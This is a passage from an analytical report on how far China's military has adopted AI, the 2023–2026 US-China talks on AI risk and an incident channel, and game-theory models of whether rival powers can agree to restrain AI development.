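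The academy's experts also warned that V3 sometimes gives unstable or high-risk tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Institutes that tested DeepSeek reported uneven delays and results they could not reliably reproduce on a strained network. These complaints are easier to believe than the promotional figures because the institutions gain little from publishing them. They also fit Jamestown's finding that some pilot projects are under way but overall adoption is still at an early stage.

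### From the parade ground to the field

On 3 September 2025, at a parade in Beijing for the 80th anniversary of the end of the Second World War, the PLA displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, very large uncrewed submarines and four-legged robots, many of them carried on trucks. Foreign officers could estimate the machines' size from photographs and use that to guess at their range and payload. They could not see how an aircraft chooses a target or whether it can fly with a piloted fighter when an enemy is jamming its radio, and they could not easily tell a working machine from a mock-up without working electronics.

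A moving demonstration is better evidence. Observers of an Atlas swarm launch can see that the drones take off in sequence and keep formation. But the organizers choose the place, the weather and the targets, and nobody tries to shoot the drones down. In February 2025, Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that runs on DeepSeek and can carry out support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. Party officials promoted it as a sign of progress, which is a reason to wait for evidence from the units that would use it in combat.

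The table shows how far several systems have progressed. "Not confirmed" means that the public evidence described here is inconclusive, and the PLA may well have done more in secret.

| System | Requested | Bought | Displayed | Fielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools built on DeepSeek | Yes | Yes, mostly from private firms | Norinco's P60 | Pilot projects |
| Drone swarms | Yes | Research and prototypes | Atlas | Not confirmed |
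| Robot dogs | Yes | Not confirmed | Drills and the 2025 parade | Not confirmed |
| Library for making deepfakes | Yes | Not confirmed | No | Not confirmed |
| Automatic tracking from satellites | Yes | Presumably | No | Beginning |

In November 2024, the PLA issued a tender for robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had fulfilled it. State media have shown armed robot dogs made by Unitree in drills, but a robot that follows an operator in a filmed drill is much simpler than a pack that scouts by itself.

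The strongest official claim about fielding comes from the Department of Defense, which reports that the PLA is investing in and fielding automated detection and tracking from satellites in low orbit. This would help the PLA follow American ships, and AI is already good at this kind of repetitive image analysis. The department also says that China has more than 500 satellites capable of reconnaissance, but elsewhere it counts more than 359 in January 2024 and 67 launches during the year, which makes only about 426. It may have used a broader definition for the larger total.

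The department is less definite about other uses of AI. It judges that the PLA is "almost certainly" working to add AI to its war games. The latest edition of its report, published in December 2025, mostly covers 2024, so it omits most of the PLA's work with DeepSeek.

Exports could eventually provide better evidence, because foreign buyers may use Chinese weapons in real wars and foreign experts may recover the wreckage. China has sold armed drones, mainly remotely piloted ones, to the Middle East for years. In November 2019 Mark Esper, then US defense secretary, said that Chinese manufacturers were also selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes. The advertising does not prove that these drones can choose targets well or that any buyer has let them do so. If the drones work as advertised, a US-China agreement limited to the two countries' own forces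 would not cover those sold to other buyers.

### Compared with the United States

The United States is ahead in using AI in war. Its forces used AI to help plan the air campaign against Iran. The PLA has no comparable experience, and its best-known results come from simulations, university papers and exercises. Combat use gives American engineers combat data and complaints from users, which the PLA's researchers say they lack, but it doesn't show that the American software gave good advice.

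American staff also have wide access to commercial models. In December 2025 the Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give millions of its personnel access to these models, starting with Google's Gemini. It later said xAI's Grok models would follow in early 2026, according to DefenseScoop. The first reactions were mixed. A large number of accounts is evidence of access, but officers could still use the models mainly for routine work such as writing emails.

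American announcements should be read as cautiously as Chinese ones. The Pentagon aimed to deploy thousands of autonomous drones by the end of 2025, but Reuters reported this as a goal, not a result. The United States also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command. Until that command has forces and a record of operations, it is no better evidence of American fighting power than a PLA request for a swarm is of China's.

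American companies still lead in the most advanced AI models and, by a wider margin, in chips. The Pentagon found that Chinese developers narrowed the gap in language models during 2024. Probasco and colleagues warn that better models at American companies do not guarantee that the US military will adopt AI faster than the PLA. A brigade may benefit more from a slightly weaker model that it uses every day than from a stronger one that it is not allowed to connect to its sensors.

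The United States also has quieter submarines and is better equipped to fight undersea, which helps explain why the PLA issues so many requests about sonar. China is a leader in facial recognition, and US officials acknowledge that it has more uncrewed aircraft. It may also have an advantage in buying equipment generally. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026) reports a Washington consultancy's finding that China now spends more on military equipment each year than the United States does. That spending covers ships and shells as well as software, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. But it matters after the prototype stage, because a military with a useful drone program still has to buy enough drones to run it.

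## The record of US-China talks on AI

Washington and Beijing began talking about AI while the PLA was buying prototypes. Three years of meetings have produced a few sentences that both governments published: humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, officials will discuss the risks and benefits of AI, and there will be a channel for reporting incidents. A senior American official has also described a broader understanding about human involvement in military decisions, but neither government included it in its written statements.

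### From California to Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. According to the White House readout, they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between the two governments. They did not make the joint pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command that press reports had predicted. They agreed to restore high-level military contacts, which Beijing had cut off in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan.

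Officials took six months to arrange the first meeting on AI. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the agencies that handle science, industry, economic planning and the internet. Neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants, so the people who buy and use military AI were apparently absent.

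Before the meeting, US officials said that they wanted to compare views on risk, expected no joint statement and would not negotiate over technology controls. The Chinese delegation brought up the controls anyway. Beijing also wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. The meeting showed that the two governments could discuss the subject, but it ended without a joint statement or a date for another round.

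No second round followed. On 17 July 2024 China suspended its separate talks with the United States on arms control and nonproliferation, arguing that American arms sales to Taiwan had spoiled the political atmosphere such talks require. The suspension did not formally apply to AI, but it closed the obvious forum for discussing how AI might affect nuclear forces. Beijing probably valued the talks at least as much for leverage as for protection against accidents, since a government concerned mainly with accidents would have had little reason to stop them over an arms sale.

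### One sentence on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the two men had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The presidents also called for developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible" way. China had asked for prudence in its 2021 position paper, and American diplomats preferred the word "responsible".

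The nuclear sentence is still the most precise commitment on military AI that both governments have published, because it requires human control over one specific decision. It required little change from either government, since neither had announced any plan to let a machine order a nuclear attack. It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so software may still detect a supposed attack, estimate its size and rank the possible responses before a president hears about it. A conventional strike on missile launchers that AI had located would not violate the commitment, although Chinese researchers fear that kind of attack most.

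Beijing didn't build on the Lima wording. Its arms control white paper of November 2025 repeats only the older, general promise of human control over weapons. For more than a year after Lima, neither government reported any official talks on AI.

### AI joins the trade talks

Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the first US president to do so since 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 17 May, presented the summit as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry. It opened with an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. The two governments repeated this wording in September but added "respect" before fairness and reciprocity.

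The addition matters for AI because Beijing applies the formula to AI talks. On 28 September, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described talking to Washington about AI as a natural part of building the relationship the formula describes, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？* (2026). If the AI talks belong to a relationship based on respect, Beijing can also suspend them when it feels disrespected by Washington, as it did with arms control talks in 2024.

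The new AI talks began as part of a trade negotiation. The two countries' economic teams, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reported that a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman announced the next day that the teams had held their "first dialogue" on AI during this eighth round of trade consultations. It was the first under the new arrangement, though officials had already met in Geneva. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a reprint of a Xinhua report, called the consultations "candid, in-depth and constructive", which is standard diplomatic language for talks that involved polite disagreement.

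Bessent had arrived with a proposal for reporting AI incidents. An ninh Thủ đô's *Mỹ*, a Vietnamese account, links the proposal to worries about cyberattacks, misuse of biotechnology, failures of autonomous systems and threats to critical infrastructure. Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制* (2026) reports that the two men discussed a mechanism for incidents serious enough to affect national security. That would have been at least a rough threshold, but it does not appear in the text the governments published a few days later.

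China's commerce ministry said on 28 September that He Lifeng and Bessent would establish the dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This gives the talks advantages that the Geneva talks lacked. Both men are much more senior than the officials who met in Geneva, they see each other often, and each can take a problem to his president.

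It also means a quarrel over tariffs could now stop the AI talks. Neither man commands troops, so He Lifeng would need Xi to turn any promise about weapons into an order, and Bessent would need the Pentagon to do the same.

### The September texts, line by line

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its list of results late on 25 September, and the State Council published China's list the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both lists.

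| Point | White House, 25 September | State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" in place of "SI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
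| Incidents | Agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agreement to establish the same channel for "AI incidents" |
| Name for the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement |

The passages match so closely that officials must have negotiated the wording together, so both governments are committed to the dialogue, its purpose, another exchange and a channel. The difference over the date is trivial. A meeting in October would have fit the White House's wording but not the State Council's, but the commerce ministry soon settled on "before the end of November", which fits both.

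Neither text contains a commitment to limit, test or disclose anything. The governments can "exchange views" just by meeting. They had only agreed to establish the channel, so it did not exist yet.

The White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported this as fact. But when reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry, it politely avoided agreeing, saying that China valued the American position and respected the American wording, and that the parties could continue to discuss the matter and seek consensus. Beijing's list, published after the White House's, still used "AI" throughout. In this case at least, the White House overstated what Xi had accepted, which is a reason to be careful with any American account of a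 Chinese commitment that Beijing has not published.

The different names could also cause disputes over which incidents to report. The White House treats "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the two texts ought to cover the same incidents. But in ordinary English the term means a machine more intelligent than people, so an official who did not want to report a malfunctioning drone could argue that it did not count because it was not superintelligent.

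Neither government has defined an AI incident. The term might or might not cover an American laboratory losing control of a model for an hour, or a PLA drone straying into Japanese airspace because of a software fault. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

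The two militaries are working on another agreement that may overlap with the AI safety channel. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of the eight items. A separate paragraph after the list says the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments decided to speed up this work. An incident with an autonomous weapon could fall under the AI channel, the military memorandum or both, and the published texts do not show which.

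The two militaries met again in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November that year, where they discussed safety at sea and in the air and settled the agenda for a working group in 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026). The newspaper's summary of the defence ministry's announcement does not mention AI or the memorandum.

### What the presidents wanted

Trump and Xi described the purpose of the talks very differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that this was "China's position also". Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes Xi calling on both countries, on the second day of his visit, to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control", which is compatible with Trump's position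 only if AI is already under control.

Xi also wanted more than safety talks. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, as summarized in Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*, he told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, and should work together to prevent misuse. The first point is most naturally read as an objection to export controls. A social media account run by the state broadcaster cited his phrase about AI, "develop it well, manage it well", as a sign that Beijing had both shared benefits and shared dangers in mind.

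Trump publicly rejected the first part, telling reporters on 26 September that he would rather not integrate the two countries' AI programmes because the United States was far ahead. According to An ninh Thủ đô, he also said that he and Xi had not spent much time on AI, and had spent most of it on the new name. If so, the two economic teams probably worked out most of the agreement before the presidents met.

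The published agreement is much closer to what Washington wanted than to what Beijing wanted. China has long argued for broad rules negotiated through the UN, including ethical guidelines and procedures to keep AI under human control, while the United States has preferred narrow arrangements for warning of incidents. Lianhe Zaobao notes that Reuters and The New York Times both drew this comparison. When a foreign journalist asked whether Beijing had accepted the American approach, Guo did not deny it, but replied that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to Washington directly.

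Beijing may have judged that only a narrow agreement was on offer and that it had little to lose by accepting one. The agreement does not restrict Chinese weapons, and it gives China a regular opportunity to raise export controls with the treasury secretary. Washington got a warning channel without giving up any controls. The two governments could therefore accept the deal for largely unrelated reasons, which made it easier to reach but doesn't mean they would agree on anything more demanding.

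### Bessent's speech in November

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on 10 November, to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as saying he expected the two sides to compare how they check advanced models before release and to discuss how people can stay "firmly in command" of the technology. He also said the two countries were still establishing the incident channel.

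Testing before release and human command are more specific than anything in the September texts. But Bessent presented them as expectations, and the Chinese September text contains neither. He also warned that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

The idea of discussing tests has at least reached Chinese readers. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an essay in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, argued that the next subject worth discussing was what developers must do before they release a system. An outside contributor's essay in a commercial magazine does not show what the government thinks, but it suggests that the subject is not taboo.

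The two governments would find it easier to agree to exchange testing methods than to require their use. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The treasury secretary can explain to Beijing how American laboratories test their models, but he cannot promise that all of them will run those tests if Trump does not want to require it.

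### The understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Three days earlier the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on advanced chips. Bessent described the result on the television channel CNBC on 20 November. In a Reuters report carried as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he put the agreement in three ways:

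- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Bessent seems to have meant these as one idea, but they would have very different effects. The first covers every military decision, however small, while the third covers only the start of a major operation. The table applies both to four invented cases.

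| Case | Humans involved in any military decision | No major operation launched without a human |
|---|---|---|
| A president orders a nuclear strike that software recommended | Allowed | Allowed |
| A general orders an air campaign, and drones then choose and attack targets by themselves | Forbidden, unless the general's order counts as involvement | Allowed |
| A sailor switches on a ship's gun, which then shoots down incoming missiles automatically | Forbidden, on a strict reading | Allowed |
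| Software attacks a power grid without anyone's approval | Forbidden | Forbidden, if the attack is "major" |

Read strictly, the first version would ban the automatic guns that American and Chinese warships already carry to defend against missiles. No navy would give these up, because a sailor could not react in time. The third version permits nearly everything either military is known to be building. It has the same loophole as the *PLA Daily*'s line that the commander decides, since both allow the only human decision to come at the very start.

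The second version falls between the others. Its meaning depends on how "autonomous" and "major" are defined, and neither government has published a definition of either word for this purpose. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which the governments used in Lima. An officer who is notified that an attack has begun is involved in it but doesn't control it. Bessent's account of Shenzhen covers far more decisions than the narrow, fairly strict Lima sentence, but it requires much less of the people who take part in them.

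VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the Shenzhen talks, Chinese or American, included the agreement. The Lima sentence appeared in both governments' accounts, whereas the Shenzhen agreement comes from an American official who summarized, in a television interview a day later, what two other men had said.

Bessent's account is still plausible. Xi had publicly called for human control of AI in September, he had accepted the nuclear sentence in 2024, and Chinese diplomats have promised human control of weapons in general since at least 2021. Xi would have had no reason to object if Trump proposed something similar. But the dispute over "super intelligence" shows that this administration can mistake a polite reply for an agreement. Most likely, the two presidents did say something of this kind but nobody tried to put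 it in writing, perhaps because they would then have had to define "major".

Because the understanding has no text, neither country's officers have a written rule to follow, and neither country's diplomats can quote one if the other's military ignores it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that he agreed with the principle, but that unless governments define which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also wanted researchers to work out concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or escalates a war, since few exist. Such scenarios would give negotiators specific cases to rule out.

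In Shenzhen, Trump said publicly that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but also that "we have to watch it". Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy, which he expected to continue as before.

### Whether the dialogue met in November

The governments had promised another session of the AI dialogue in November, but it is not clear whether they held one. Shortly after the Shenzhen summit, 聯合新聞網 reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date. It also reported that their teams had discussed the agenda, participants and topics in person and online.

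That report is a weak basis for the date. It says the September session left the next one open to any time in the fourth quarter, but both official texts specify November. It also says Bessent confirmed on 10 November that preparations for a new round had begun, but his quoted words are about having established the dialogue. A caption to Abiri's essay, published on 24 November, said only that the next session would be in November.

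By early December no public report had confirmed that the November session took place. He Lifeng and Bessent would presumably have led it, since the commerce ministry had named them as heads of the dialogue. Chinese state media reported the September talks within a day, so a week without news is some evidence that the November session was postponed or produced nothing worth announcing, though the governments could have met quietly.

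Neither government had announced that the incident channel was working. According to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit, at Trump's Doral resort in Miami. It will be their fourth meeting of the year and an obvious occasion to announce the channel's staff and rules, or to write down what they agreed in Shenzhen. If they do neither, the September texts will remain the only joint written result of the year's talks on AI.

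### How the two governments behave in wider forums

Both governments have also had many chances to accept rules on military AI alongside other countries, but they have taken fewer of them over time.

In February 2023, at a summit on military AI in The Hague, the United States and China both endorsed a short, nonbinding call for responsible use. The United States also introduced its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which asks governments to test their systems thoroughly, to train the people who use them, and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 countries have endorsed the declaration, but China has not, even though it has similarly demanded that humans be able to suspend a weapon.

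The next summit on military AI took place in Seoul in September 2024. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action". China sent a delegation but did not endorse the document. Two months later, in Lima, Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. At the next military AI summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present supported the final document, and neither the United States nor China did.

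None of these documents was legally binding, so fear of a binding commitment cannot explain the refusals. Beijing may have disliked texts that the United States and its allies had largely shaped. The simplest explanation on the US side is the change of president, given Trump's hostility to international regulation.

In 2024 the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's UN General Assembly resolution on civilian uses of AI, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote. The two governments have been further apart on weapons. When the Assembly first voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons, in December 2023, the United States voted for it and China abstained. In December 2025 China abstained again, and the United States voted against that year's resolution.

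China's abstentions are hard to reconcile with its insistence that the UN should be the main channel. The resolutions mainly arranged more discussion of these weapons, so a government that wanted the UN to write rules for them could have voted in favor. Beijing seems to want the UN to lead but also to avoid being rushed into a treaty on weapons that the PLA is developing. American policy has changed more than China's. In under three years, the United States went from writing a declaration on military AI to voting against a resolution on the subject, while its talks with China became its main diplomatic effort on AI risk.

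The slower negotiations in Geneva on autonomous weapons, where China presented its five traits in 2018, were supposed to conclude in 2026. Governments had asked the expert group to finish its work before the treaty's review conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November. The conference decides by consensus, so the United States, China and Russia can each block a new agreement there. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that same week. Diplomats who had worked on the definitions for years were due to be at the conference and could have helped turn the presidents' understanding about human involvement into a rule, but Bessent did not mention the conference when he described what the two had agreed.

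## Theoretical arguments for and against cooperation between rivals

Washington and Beijing have given up little in the agreements they have reached so far. Game theorists and other researchers have used formal models to study whether two rivals could sensibly agree to give up more. The answer depends largely on whether each government would prefer mutual restraint to racing ahead alone, which the models cannot determine.

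The argument for cooperation has three premises: some dangers of AI could harm both countries, whichever one causes them; how cautious each government is depends on what it expects the other to do; and communication can change those expectations. If these are true, both governments may be racing only because each expects the other to race, and talks could move them to an outcome both prefer.

The premise about shared danger is the easiest to support. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary paper, points out that criminals have stolen and used cyberweapons developed by the US government, putting Americans at risk along with everyone else. AI software built to attack networks could spread in the same way. But some dangers fall mostly on one side. A PLA drone that hit the wrong target in the Taiwan Strait would harm the people it hit, and China would suffer only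 if somebody retaliated.

### The restraint game

Suppose each government must decide whether to let software launch cyberattacks without a person's approval. Restraint means requiring approval, and racing means not requiring it. The table shows what one country gets in each case, using invented numbers.

| | Rival is restrained | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country is restrained | *a* = 4 | *d* = 0 |
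| This country races | *b* = 3 | *c* = 2 |

The example assumes that *a* > *b* ≥ *c* > *d*. Each country does best when both show restraint and worst when only it does, because its rival's attacks are then faster.

If a government believes its rival will be restrained with probability *p*, restraint is worth *pa* + (1 − *p*)*d* on average and racing is worth *pb* + (1 − *p*)*c*. Restraint is the better choice when

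*p* > (*c* − *d*) / ((*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*)).

Here *c* − *d* is what a country loses by showing restraint when its rival races, and *a* − *b* is what it loses by racing when its rival shows restraint. With the numbers in the table, the threshold is 2/3, so a government that thought its rival had a 50% chance of showing restraint would race, even though it would prefer that neither country did.

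Early warning makes restraint less risky. If a country learned quickly that its rival had removed the human approvers, it could disconnect its most important networks before an attack. If this raises *d* from 0 to 1, the threshold falls to 1/2.

If *b* is greater than *a*, a country should race whatever it expects its rival to do. With *b* = 5, racing yields 5 instead of 4 against a restrained rival and 2 instead of 0 against a racing one. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and they call the game in the table a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Trust helps only if both countries prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. If Beijing would rather race alone, it will race whatever it expects Washington to do, and Washington will race too once it realizes this.

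The game also shows a weakness in the premise about communication. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 2, a government that has already decided to race still does better if its rival is restrained. It would therefore promise restraint whether or not it meant to keep the promise, so its rival should give the promise little weight. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which argues against racing to build superintelligence, accordingly treats a public statement as a weak commitment and puts more trust in verification. The channel the two governments agreed on in September does not solve the problem, because neither published text requires anyone to report anything.

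### Which ordering is real

People who want the United States to race generally believe that *b* is greater than *a*. They are usually thinking of superintelligence in its ordinary sense, which is AI that is far better than people at nearly everything. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Katzke and Futerman quote, wrote that those who have it "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI as capable as people.

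Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring military dominance, but conclude that winning the race to build it could be worse than mutual restraint. A technology able to overwhelm a nuclear power would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it.

A government might build superintelligence even if it knew it could lose control of it. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If a Chinese superintelligence is as bad for Washington as losing control, building is the smaller risk. But if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, Washington would do better to hold back.

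Katzke and Futerman's payoff table mistakenly gives 2 to a country that shows restraint alone and 0 to one that races alone, the reverse of what their argument requires. With the two swapped, the payoffs are 10, 2, 1 and 0, and the threshold is only 1/9. They infer that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. That follows if mutual restraint is worth five times as much as racing alone, but the 10 is only illustrative.

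Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also reject the prisoner's dilemma, which they identify as a central tenet of the case for racing. They argue that supporters of racing may overestimate its gains and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the choice to race as depending on several quantities, including how much the winner gains over the loser and how likely a catastrophe is. The paper assumes that a country that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. Nobody knows the true figure, and a government that estimated it at 1% could reasonably choose differently.

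The two countries may also be playing more than one game. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In its scenario on autonomous weapons, a country does best by accelerating while its rival keeps to a limit. This is an assumption, but a sensible one. The PLA would gain a great deal from drone swarms that the United States had given up, whereas Washington gains nothing when Chinese warning software mistakes a harmless event for a missile. If so, the two governments should find it easier to agree on reporting accidents than on limiting weapons, which fits what they have done so far.

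Even Katzke and Futerman think that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because the military and civilian uses of general-purpose systems are nearly indistinguishable and both will be widespread. They want to restrict only projects to build superintelligence, which they expect to need very large and visible data centres. Their argument therefore gives little reason to expect a treaty on the decision support software that the PLA is buying.

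### Racing to the precipice

The restraint game treats racing as a yes-or-no choice and ignores who is ahead. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

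A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ determines how much capability matters compared with taking fewer precautions. When µ is large, a weaker team can seldom overtake a stronger one just by dropping its precautions.

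Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the laggard must cut its own to just below *s* − Δ to win, so winning is worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The laggard has no reason to compete if *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader sets *s* to Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 60%.

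Their formulas also give the average risk for different states of knowledge. The table applies them to two teams.

| Enmity (*e*) | µ | No capabilities known | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind has less reason to gamble. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners, so the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams will also cut corners if they are close in capability, so more information about rivals can raise the risk. The third row shows an exception, where enmity is lower and capability matters less.

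The result is a warning about sharing information on who is ahead, not on what a rival intends or what has gone wrong in its laboratories. The restraint game suggests that reliable information about intentions can help, and an accident report may reveal a danger without revealing much about who is ahead. Anyone can already compare the publicly released AI models of American and Chinese companies, though not their unreleased models or the PLA's own systems. If the two governments compare how they test advanced models, as Bessent expects, they would be wiser to exchange methods than scores.

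### When luck, delay and secrecy matter

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect the outcome. Their decisiveness parameter, *m*, sets how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. In their main example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6, the level at which a team leading by 0.2 in the score wins roughly 77% of the time. In a less decisive race, a country gains less by cutting corners, and a country that can see it is far behind may stop competing.

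Much of the contest in military AI is probably not very decisive, because militaries adopt new models slowly and having better models does not reliably give a country more fighting power than its rival. This favours openness. A race to superintelligence could be much more decisive if the people who fear one are right about how quickly the winner would pull ahead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser can cause a disaster with its own tests. In these races, each country takes fewer precautions because they offer less protection when its rival may be careless, and the overall risk rises. This is closer to the US-China case than a race in which only the winner can cause a disaster, since both militaries will deploy what they build.

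In Stafford and colleagues' model, countries can wait and learn before using a risky technology. A country that is behind holds back unless it catches up if it is only moderately hostile or not very capable, but gambles on an unsafe version if it is capable and very hostile. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development at different levels of risk, and falling behind made them choose the unsafe kind. This lends the model only modest support, because governments have staffs, rivals and voters that people in an experiment don't.

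*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two competing firms would voluntarily slow down. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm picks a speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. Whenever the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

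The outcome depends on how the risk compares with two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, these are 0.5 and 1. If the risk is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown. If it is above 1, they can, and racing forever is not stable. Between 0.5 and 1, either a joint slowdown or a race can last, and each firm does best by doing what it expects the other to do, as in the restraint game. In one of the paper's examples from this middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses only about 1.5% of its expected profit, but that is enough to make it race.

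Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. With *g* = 0.75 they are 0.25 and 0.5, so firms facing a constant risk of 0.9 would move from the middle range to the range where only the slowdown is stable. This is an argument for cooperating on safety research, although the speed of that research is an input to the model, which does not show that cooperation would raise it.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm can hide new capabilities before deploying them, a slowdown in the middle range lasts only if the hiding period is short enough. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about firms that cannot observe each other well. When the risk is high, each firm would stop if its rival did, but both continue while waiting for the other to stop first. This problem is serious for governments because the PLA and the Pentagon hide far more than companies do.

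### The case for keeping a lead

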